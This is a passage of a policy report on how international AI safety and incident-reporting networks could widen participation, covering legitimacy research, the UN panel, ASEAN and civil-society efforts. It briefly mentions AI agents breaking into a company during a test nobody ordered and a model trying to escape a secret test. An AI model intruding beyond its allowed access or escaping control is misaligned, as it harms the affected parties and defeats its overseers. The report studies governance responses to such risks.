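The earlier example shows why tiers are attractive. Suppose the ten old members each share 24 findings with everyone and another six only with one another. They see all 300 of their own findings and the newcomer's 30, while the newcomer sees 240 of theirs. The newcomer may respond to this imbalance by sending less, but even if it sends only 10 findings, the old members still have 310, more than they had before. On these figures, tiers work better for the old members than either exclusion or full admission, as long as the newcomer sends something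 and nothing leaks from the inner group.

China might refuse the lower rank, especially now that it has its own bodies where it can set the agenda. IAPS acknowledges that formal ranks could disappoint some participants. It suggests first admitting particular Chinese institutions or scientists as observers to temporary projects, so that a failed collaboration would end with the project. Britain set a precedent at its 2023 AI Safety Summit, when it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

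Membership tiers could also reduce diversity among the members who make decisions. IAPS would reserve core membership for countries that show a strong commitment to AI safety, for example by having a well-resourced institute. If applied strictly, that criterion could move Kenya to a lower tier.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes an arrangement much narrower than membership. Each government would voluntarily tell the other the technical facts about urgent AI incidents that threaten both, such as a malfunction, a loss of control, or the theft of a model by criminals. The channel would exclude attacks by either state, intelligence, questions of blame, and slow problems such as a model gradually becoming less reliable.

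If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shenzhen instead of Hugging Face in July 2026, Chinese investigators might have taken it for an American attack. An official in Washington could have used the channel to explain that a test had gone wrong and that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But the official could not have said so until OpenAI worked out its role a week later, and even then OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to tell the government. Karson and Koh accept that weak reporting inside both countries could cause confusion, but they would start anyway because building a channel takes time and the risks are growing quickly.

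Older hotlines between the United States and China have worked badly in crises. China did not answer calls on the line between the two capitals after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies with technical staff to run the AI channel and to use it regularly between emergencies. One option they describe would connect the State Department and the American AI institute with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator.

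The two governments have since agreed to create a channel, but their talks on AI began as part of trade negotiations. The first dialogue took place in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed on a line for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) cites a White House fact sheet for this, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms it from the Chinese side. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the dialogue but said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI.

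In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

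Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to have been no public report since that it took place or that the line is working.

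The link with trade makes the channel vulnerable. Karson and Koh mention the American fear that China would demand concessions for taking part, and tariff negotiations give both sides more opportunities to make such demands. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology and Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A 2026 editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. If the dispute worsens, the AI channel could fall out of use, as the older ones did. But trade officials meet often (September's talks were their eighth round), so they may keep it in regular use.

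Even a reliable line would connect only two governments. If a Chinese model caused an emergency in Kenya, the Kenyan government would hear about it through this line only if the US or Chinese government decided to pass on the warning.

### A rapid-response network

In early 2026, Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* called for a broader, standing network of AI safety institutes in Britain, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed borders. Separate agreements would require governments to respond to warnings as far as their own laws allowed.

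The article's main example is Grok's mass production of sexualised images of real people. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network linked to Grok. The company then blocked the images only where they were illegal.

Faster data sharing would probably have changed little, because the images were public and regulators reacted within days. The regulators lacked authority over the company outside their own borders. The proposed duty to respond addresses that problem more directly, but it would have to bind regulators, since many safety institutes can't give companies orders.

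A binding deadline also brings back the problem of candour. A member that had to tell China about every cross-border incident within two days could protect itself by investigating slowly or defining incidents narrowly, and the other members would find this hard to prove. Members have little to hide about harms that are already public, so they would lose almost nothing by including China in those reports. The arrangement would be least dependable when a model is stolen or an agent escapes, which is when the affected countries most need an early warning.

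The proposed list of members is also narrower than it first appears. It includes China and India but leaves out Kenya, so it has no African member. It also omits Malaysia and Indonesia, the two countries that banned Grok outright.

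## Whether uneven membership weakens a network's authority

If that rapid-response network issued a warning, Malaysia and Indonesia might well distrust it because the network had left them out. Political scientists would call this a question of legitimacy, which has two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the *sociological* sense if people believe it has the right to do what it does, and in the *normative* sense if it really has that right. A testing network could win everyone's trust with methods that miss half the dangers, or do excellent work that Indonesians reject because no Indonesian took part. Surveys can measure sociological legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

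### Three sources of legitimacy

Much of the research on international bodies starts from a distinction the political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew for the European Union. *Input* legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, and *output* legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds *throughput*, the quality of the process in between, which covers how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation it is.

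NAAIMES, the ten-member government testing network, does poorly on input. Its members account for about a seventh of the world's population, and neither Brazil nor Nigeria belongs. Its record on throughput is mixed. Anyone can read its guidance, but there seem to be no public minutes showing who proposed what or why the members chose AI agents as their next priority. Its best claim is on output, since guidance that helped a testing firm in Bogotá catch a dangerous fault would benefit Colombians even though Colombia had no part in writing it. But this claim holds only if the network studies problems that matter in Colombia.

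*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a normative standard for global bodies after rejecting three simpler tests. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is better but still inadequate, because weak states often have no practical choice but to join, and democratic governments are accountable to their own voters, not to the foreigners their decisions affect. That objection applies to NAAIMES, since most of its members are democracies. The third test, global democracy, would need a worldwide public and supporting institutions that do not exist.

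Their own standard has three substantive criteria and a demand for openness. The last column applies it to NAAIMES.

| Requirement | What it means | How NAAIMES does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Passes easily |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better | Probably passes, as no other body seems to run similar joint tests between governments |
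| Institutional integrity | Its conduct does not grossly contradict its stated goals and procedures | Doubtful, as its 2024 mission included broader participation but its membership has not changed |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get the information they need to dispute its goals and whom it answers to | Weak, as non-members have no obvious way to contest its priorities |

The more of the three substantive criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though they are not strict conditions. People should try to reform a legitimate but flawed institution before they reject it. Accountability must also be of the right kind. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. By this standard, NAAIMES needs a way for outsiders to dispute what it measures and get a public answer, but it doesn't need a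 seat for every country.

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that issue rules and attach consequences to them, such as the World Trade Organization. NAAIMES gives no orders, so its authority needs less justification, though it would need more if governments made its methods compulsory.

### Does wider participation raise acceptance?

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a late 2016 experiment with about 5,700 people, split fairly evenly between Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. A control group rated its confidence in an institution from 0 to 10. Six other groups, of about 820 people each, read one favourable statement before giving their rating, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Each person completed three rounds, covering the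 UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund.

| What the statement said about the institution | Rise in average confidence |
|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It takes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It takes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
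| It gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six statements raised confidence, but an equal say raised it least and had no statistically significant effect in any of the three fields on its own. Efficient decision-making had nearly twice the effect. If admitting more members made a network much slower, it might therefore lose more public confidence than it gained, though the differences between the statements are small.

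A later experiment, run in May 2019 and reported in *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023), produced a different ranking. In it, 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans saw pairs of invented organisations that differed in several ways at once, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. Giving citizens a say, rather than only powerful countries, raised confidence by 0.63 points in Germany and 0.55 in the United States. Solving most of the important problems rather than few of them raised it by only 0.39 and 0.29 points, respectively. Making information about decisions public rather than confidential raised it by about 0.46 points in both countries.

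The ranking may have changed because the two experiments made different comparisons. The first gave people good news about an equal say. The second compared a say for citizens with control by the powerful, and people tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good. This suggests that NAAIMES could lose more trust by looking like a club of rich countries than it gains from its technical successes. Admitting Nigeria's government would make it look less like such a club, but would not give Nigerian citizens a say. The main results also cover only people who passed an attention check, 66% of the Americans and 54% of the Germans. Most people have probably never heard of NAAIMES, and give it less attention than these participants gave the study.

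Other studies also find that people distrust small groups and dominant states. Gampfer's *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC* (2016) found low public support in the United States and India for small "climate clubs" of countries, although support rose when clubs combined benefits for members with sanctions against outsiders. Arias and Hulvey (2024) found that, in Brazil and France, Chinese leadership of the UN lowered its legitimacy and American leadership of international organisations lowered theirs. But Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, a survey of around 42,000 people in 17 countries, found that most did not see global governance as highly undemocratic.

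In the closest study on AI, which dates from December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation, but only about three points more likely if regulation was international rather than national. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Brazil, India and South Africa have no seat in NAAIMES, whereas the United States was its first chair. The study did not cover which countries should belong to an international body, so its results don't establish whether a ten-member network would satisfy the people who want one.

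### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best real case of how broad membership affects an institution's authority. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to publish yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It reviews existing research and doesn't collect incidents or test models, so it is not a monitoring network. Secretary-General António Guterres chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. IISD (2026), a Canadian think tank, lists the members' countries, which divide between the UN's regional groups as follows.

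| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | NAAIMES seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 1 (Kenya) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 0, though the EU's seat covers several countries |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 15 | 37.5% | 5, and the EU |

Africa's share of the panel is close to its share of the world's population. Asia and the Pacific have more than half of the world's people but only a quarter of the places, so the panel still favours the West, though far less than NAAIMES does.

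This breadth did not bring agreement. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans were on the list, so the United States was objecting to the UN's role and not to being left out. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank. Adding a member can therefore reduce trust in an institution as well as increase it.

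Governments had already argued about how involved they should be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says they wanted a modest link between governments and the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence because they wanted to protect the scientific credibility of the panel's output. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

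The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and the first full report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Critics soon questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give amounts, conditions or the members' own interests, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These complaints are about throughput, and a better regional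 spread can't resolve them.

### Who decides what counts as safety

The panel's report went to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The safety session was about making national rules compatible, which Orembo argues assumed that countries already agreed on what safety is. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks.

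Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, had made a similar case in February at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Thigo pointed out that Kenya was the only NAAIMES member from the Global South, and called a model that leaves out most of the world "not acceptable", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Thigo also described benchmarks, the standard tests that laboratories use to compare AI models, as a form of power. Whoever writes them decides which harms to measure and what counts as safe performance, and Thigo did not want a handful of institutions to make those choices for everyone.

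Seats would partly meet Pakistan's objection, because members help write the guidance. They would do less to meet Costa Rica's, because a panel that reviews existing research depends on what researchers have studied, however well it balances its own members. If nobody has studied automated loan decisions in Nairobi, for example, eight African members would have little to cite on the subject. Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

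Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less space to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The match doesn't prove that those members caused the emphasis. Orembo cites the same report for its finding that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, so the panel did not ignore the subject. But the emphasis was still a choice, and McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political even for a body with a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate".

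### Would excluded states ignore warnings?

There is almost no direct evidence on this, partly because NAAIMES issues no public warnings, so no one can study whether they are ignored. The surveys measure citizens' confidence, which may have little effect on how a health ministry responds to a report that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses, because the ministry has good reason to act whoever found the fault.

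Some governments without a seat already accept the network's work. Bahrain and Norway, which are outside both NAAIMES and the EU, were among the first to sign the Paris Call, which proposes to build on that work. Both are rich countries that chose to sign, so their signatures don't show how Pakistan or Nigeria would respond. Membership does not guarantee support either, since the United States voted against a panel with two American members.

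Trust probably matters most when outsiders can't check a warning. If NAAIMES published a harmless example of a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, officials in Jakarta could test it themselves. But if it warned that an unreleased model had tried to escape from a secret test, the officials would have to take NAAIMES's word for it.

There is better evidence that countries stop supplying information when they think the terms are unfair, as Indonesia did with its bird flu samples. Indonesia already took part in the WHO's network, so its complaint was more about the terms than about being left out. An AI network that collected reports from African hospitals but let only rich countries decide how to use them could lose those reports in the same way.

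### Can a token member lend authority without having influence?

A *token member* helps an institution claim to represent a group by being present, but has little effect on the institution's decisions. Members can be token even when they have equal votes. Suppose a ten-member body that includes Kenya needs six votes to adopt a proposal. Kenya's vote would decide the result about a quarter of the time if the other nine members each voted at random, but almost never if they usually voted together.

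NAAIMES seems to work by consensus, since objections from some members stopped a name change in July 2025. Under consensus, Kenya could block a proposal but could not make the network study credit scoring unless the other members agreed.

Kenya has had some influence on the joint tests through its fraud tasks and knowledge of Swahili, but the tests still left out the lenders, welfare offices and identity schemes that worry Orembo. Without public minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the other members overruled Kenya, Kenya never raised the subject, or everyone thought such work belonged elsewhere.

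The survey experiments offer indirect evidence that a token member could add to a network's authority. One sentence about an equal say raised people's confidence slightly, although they could not check whether it was true. A photograph of ten flags that includes Kenya's might have a similar effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

A token member can also use its position against the institution. If an institution admits one African country for appearances, that country may say so publicly, and its complaints are harder to dismiss as envy or ignorance than those of a government outside. Thigo spoke "from a position of strength", in the words of the transcript, because Kenya belonged to the network that Thigo was criticising.

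### Does balanced membership slow or weaken findings?

The UN panel's record so far suggests that regional balance need not make an institution slow. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report four months later. NAAIMES, with a quarter as many members, completed its first guidance document 20 months after its launch. The comparison is rough because summarising research is a different job from agreeing on how to test models.

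Government approval seems to cause more delay than regional balance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. In both, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The AI panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and it is unclear whether governments will be able to filter their reports. Some of the delay in the older bodies comes from more thorough scientific review, so the AI panel may be faster partly because its work is checked less.

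When the members are governments, as in NAAIMES, growth might well have greater drawbacks. RIFS (2026), a German research institute, observes that climate clubs tend to become more representative as they grow, but that growth can also bring more diverse interests, slower decisions and thinly spread resources. This warning is reasonable for NAAIMES, but its membership has never grown, so its history provides no evidence of how much growth would slow it.

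The charge that balance weakens findings is harder to judge. Tucker and colleagues say the preliminary report presents a smooth consensus, qualified only by the statement that "no member endorses every point", although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar blandness in the panel's definition of AI. The 40 experts agreed on a wording that leaves out the people who design and train the systems, so a reader could conclude that harm comes from the technology alone. But Salvaggio traces this drift through major policy definitions since 2019 and finds that the panel's wording builds on earlier texts from the OECD and the EU. Rich countries wrote most of those texts, so regional balance can hardly be the main cause.

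Forty experts from one country would also disagree, and might hide their disagreements too. Before the panel began work, Britain asked it to publish rules for handling differences of opinion. Tucker and colleagues found no account of such rules in the July report. They recommend that the panel print competing views with the evidence for each. The panel could then keep its sharper findings even if some of its 40 members don't accept them.

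## How networks can widen participation, and at what cost

Giving Nigeria a seat in NAAIMES would address some of the complaints about legitimacy, but a clinic in Kano would still have nowhere to report a faulty chatbot. A reporting system needs staff, money, a form people can understand and some reason for them to keep filling it in. Most AI projects that try to provide these things are less than two years old, so the best evidence on what works comes from other fields.

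### Regional hubs

A regional hub lets neighbouring countries share specialists that none of them could afford alone. Laos, for example, would probably struggle to keep up with half a dozen international bodies. It could more easily send its findings to one nearby office, whose staff could reproduce a fault, check whether it also occurs in Thailand and deal with the international bodies.

Southeast Asia is trying to widen participation through the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). Singapore is the only one of ASEAN's eleven members with a seat in NAAIMES. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), Malaysia proposed the network, the region's digital ministers backed it in January 2025, and a Malaysian centre then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other governments. ASEAN (2025) issued the founding declaration on 26 October at its summit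 in Kuala Lumpur. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes a voluntary, non-binding body that will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The declaration names civil society as a partner alongside companies and universities, and leaves the operating rules and funding to ministers.

In December, the plan was for Malaysia to put a detailed proposal to ASEAN ministers in January and open the ASEAN AI Safety Network's headquarters soon afterwards. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds that a secretariat would run the network, with a governing council of senior ASEAN officials setting its direction. The ministers endorsed the declaration in January, and Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) confirmed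 the location. But in July ASEAN's secretary-general still promised only that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). Since then, there seems to have been no announcement that the secretariat has opened, and no sign that the network has handled an incident.

Regional bodies often start slowly. ASEAN launched a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore in October 2024. At their summit 19 months later, ASEAN leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" the team and its information-sharing system, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026).

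A hub can also lose information. If Laos passes on half of what it finds to Kuala Lumpur, and Kuala Lumpur passes on half of that, only a quarter reaches the rest of the world. The officials on the governing council will work for governments whose own welfare or identity systems may be at fault, and a non-binding declaration gives them no duty to report. Letting members and civil-society partners contact other networks directly would reduce the loss, but would create some duplicate reports.

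The hub also depends on the data its members collect at home. Malaysia announced a national AI safety institute in July 2026 to carry out safety assessments and *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses (*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). The government was still developing the institute in late November. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that a planned law would create a system for reporting AI incidents, which the government would connect to existing channels in the health ministry and the ministry for women and families. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, mentioned children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots as one risk to watch. Databases that rely on the press probably under-count that harm, so reports from the two ministries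 could add cases those databases miss. The hub would need similar sources in most of the other member countries to cover the region.

### Civil-society networks

Many countries won't have a safety institute soon, and some governments prefer not to hear about faults in their own systems. Research groups and charities can do some of the monitoring instead. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026, Urvashi Aneja argued that such groups work close to where people use AI and can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

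The network's founders are Aneja's Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch lists the five projects Aneja announced for the first year. The last column is an assessment of what each project could contribute.

| Project | What it could add to monitoring |
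|---|---|
| Benchmarks for multilingual AI | Tests in languages that laboratories neglect |
| A classification of gender-related harms | Categories for an incident database that now has few of them |
| Guidelines for public purchasing | Contracts that oblige suppliers to report faults |
| Evaluation methods, with a study of labour markets | Ways to study harms that build up slowly |
| Evaluation of health information systems | Evidence from clinicians on whether AI tools help them |

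The work on gender may be the most useful for detecting harm. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave the example of a farming tool that speaks with a man's voice, which might raise the risk of violence against women where inequality is high. The tool's advice could be accurate, so testing its answers would not reveal the problem, and a police officer recording an assault would probably not mention the app. Someone therefore has to know that this kind of harm is possible before they can ask about it.

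By the end of May, the network had mostly announced further plans. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) introduced a Global South AI Safety Report, which will track how AI spreads, classify local harms and look for gaps in safety frameworks. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate chair it, and the first edition should appear before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. The network had also made a submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, asking for evaluators independent of the industry, among other things. A report published every year or so can change what people study, but it is too infrequent to alert a hospital to a fault within days. To send such alerts, the network would need someone to receive urgent cases and pass them on.

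Scale is a harder problem. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked at the launch how careful work with communities could extend to thousands of languages and continue after the first round of tests. Masakhane works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. A civil-society network also can't order a company to hand over its logs, and Amir Banifatemi of the consultancy Cognizant pointed out that companies currently face no penalty for being unsafe.

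The network is only partly independent of the state. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme said that the programme's staff had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier. Technology companies have also offered support. Nothing suggests that either the government or the companies have influenced the network's findings. But its partners will at some point find a fault in an Indian public service or a Microsoft product, and the network will be more credible if each partner can publish without asking the others.

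### Paying people to watch

Most nurses, reporters and charity workers who notice an AI failure have jobs other than monitoring AI, so Iradukunda urges funders to support local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, as well as governments.

A few hundred thousand dollars a year could plausibly change the African record a great deal. Suppose a fund pays 20 part-time observers in Africa $15,000 a year each, or $300,000 in all, and each documents 25 cases a year that a database's editors accept. The fund would add 500 cases a year, about twice as many as AIM seems to have for the whole continent, at $600 per case. The fund's figures are invented, and editors and travel would add to the cost.

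Funding alone can't give observers everything they need. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram fighters depended on almost a decade of local work, which a one-year grant would not have produced. Paying observers per case would encourage them to submit weak cases or report one harm as several. A fixed salary avoids that but gives an idle observer no reason to look harder, so the fund would have to check a sample of the work either way.

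Training can also help in places where people might notice a failure but could not establish that AI caused it. On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. According to The Standard, the centre will train standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff, and universities are expected to contribute courses and research. The partners have also proposed a laboratory that would test AI systems against African conditions, develop shared assessment methods and publish a baseline report on African AI standards.

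Attaching the centre to a standards authority saves the cost of a new institution but may narrow the centre's work. The centre will draw on international standards including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor trained in that standard can check whether a bank has a complaints procedure, but finding market traders who were rejected by the bank's software and never complained takes a different skill. Graduates may also leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The partners plan a summit in Mbabane in July 2027. The number of systems they have tested by then would be a better measure of progress than the number of delegates.

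### The weather precedent

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wants every country to have a minimum of AI safety infrastructure, including those that only buy their AI from abroad. He also says in *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* (The Straits Times) that countries can't rely on ad hoc arrangements to share information about incidents. Weather services have already agreed on a similar minimum and a way to help poor countries pay for it.

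A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Errors in that estimate grow and spread, so a gap in observations over West Africa can eventually spoil a forecast for Europe. In 2021 the members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) adopted detailed rules for the Global Basic Observing Network. On land, these generally require surface stations no more than 200 km apart that report hourly, and stations no more than 500 km apart that launch instrument balloons twice a day. At that spacing, a surface station covers about 40,000 square kilometres and a balloon station about 250,000, so Mozambique, with an area of about 800,000 square kilometres, needs about 20 surface stations and three or four balloon stations.

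The poorest countries and small island states were far below this, supplying less than 10% of the required data by the WMO's estimate. New equipment alone would not have closed the gap, because many existing stations had stopped reporting. According to the WMO, the number of balloon observations over Africa fell by as much as half between 2015 and 2020. Each balloon and its instruments cost perhaps $200 to $300, so two launches a day cost roughly $150,000 to $220,000 a year, excluding staff.

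The WMO, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme set up the Systematic Observations Financing Facility to deal with both problems. It began work in 2022 and aimed to raise $200 million for its first three years. A weather service from another country first helps the recipient identify gaps in its observing network. The facility then gives grants for stations and training. Once the stations are running, it contributes to their costs as long as the data reach the international system. This is simpler than the influenza framework's exchange of virus samples for vaccines and money, because the facility pays for observations whether or not there is an emergency.

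Kull, Riishojgaard and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Surface-based Meteorological Observation Data*, projected that meeting the minimum everywhere would bring benefits of more than $5 billion a year, over 25 times the costs. A simulation by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts suggested that the extra data could reduce forecast uncertainty by around 30% in parts of Africa.

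Extra observations from one region can improve forecasts there and elsewhere, but only as far as the people or software that receive them can use them. In 2006 an international research campaign greatly increased weather balloon launches in West Africa. *The Impacts of AMMA Radiosonde Data on the French Global Assimilation and Forecast System* (Faccani et al., 2009) compared forecasts with and without the extra data. Once faulty humidity readings had been corrected, the data improved rainfall forecasts for the region and forecasts for Europe two to three days ahead. In the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, however, most of the benefit disappeared within about a day because the model's own errors over Africa overwhelmed it.

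The comparison with AI has limits. People who report AI incidents may fear libel suits, and two observers may disagree about whether a chatbot caused a suicide, whereas two thermometers in the same place will give nearly the same reading. Forecasters can measure a station's contribution by rerunning a model without its data, but AI networks have only rough tools for this, such as the detection formula.

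The facility pays for stations to keep reporting even when the weather is dull, and this part of its design would transfer well. An AI fund could pay observers to file a monthly return even when they have looked and found nothing. Disease surveillance programmes often require such *nil returns* from clinics. They help distinguish a country where observers found no incidents from one where nobody reported, which incident counts can't do. Someone would have to check that the observers had looked, for instance by asking which clinics they called.

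### Reporting in more languages

A clinic worker who speaks only Swahili can't easily use an English form that asks which "AI system" failed. Translating the form is cheap, and software could handle much of the text, but reading the reports that come back costs more. A literal translation such as "thrown away water", for waters breaking, would puzzle an editor who saw only the English version. The database should therefore keep the original words, and a speaker of the language should check anything serious.

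The wording of a form may matter as much as its translation. Since most people in the South African survey had only a vague idea of what AI is, a form could ask what happened, which app or office was involved and whether the person still has the message. Staff could decide later whether AI played a part. Voice messages would help people who can't write easily, though they take longer to process and may reveal who is speaking.

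There is little evidence on how many extra reports these changes would bring, and a better reporting form can't capture harms that nobody noticed or recorded. Accepting reports in more languages will also bring more spam and more complaints unrelated to AI. If a database accepts reports in ten languages but has reviewers for only three, it will build up a backlog in the other seven.

People also stop reporting when they hear nothing back. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the Trust & Safety Foundation which found that civil society groups distrust technology companies partly because the companies rarely contact them, communicate poorly and don't follow up. The editors of an incident database could make the same mistake. A short reply in the person's own language, saying what the editors did with the report, would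 take little effort.

### Data from the companies

Observers can count the harms they find but, unlike companies, they usually don't know how many people use a system. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket (Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). The companies made two voluntary pledges, which are to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems (Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) and to strengthen their testing across languages and contexts.

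IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says that data from the first pledge should inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. The pledge was not designed for safety monitoring, but figures by country would also help to estimate exposure, which is missing from any comparison of incident rates.

Anthropic had published something close to this before the summit. Its *Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population, and found that Nigeria's share of use was about a fifth of its share of population. That is close to the level of use that would explain Africa's share of AIID's records without any under-reporting. Records may still be missing, however, because many Nigerians probably encounter AI through other products, such as Meta's assistant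 in WhatsApp, or through a bank that doesn't tell them it uses AI. With similar figures from all the signatories, broken down by language, a network could make a much better estimate of under-reporting. Global totals would be almost useless for this purpose.

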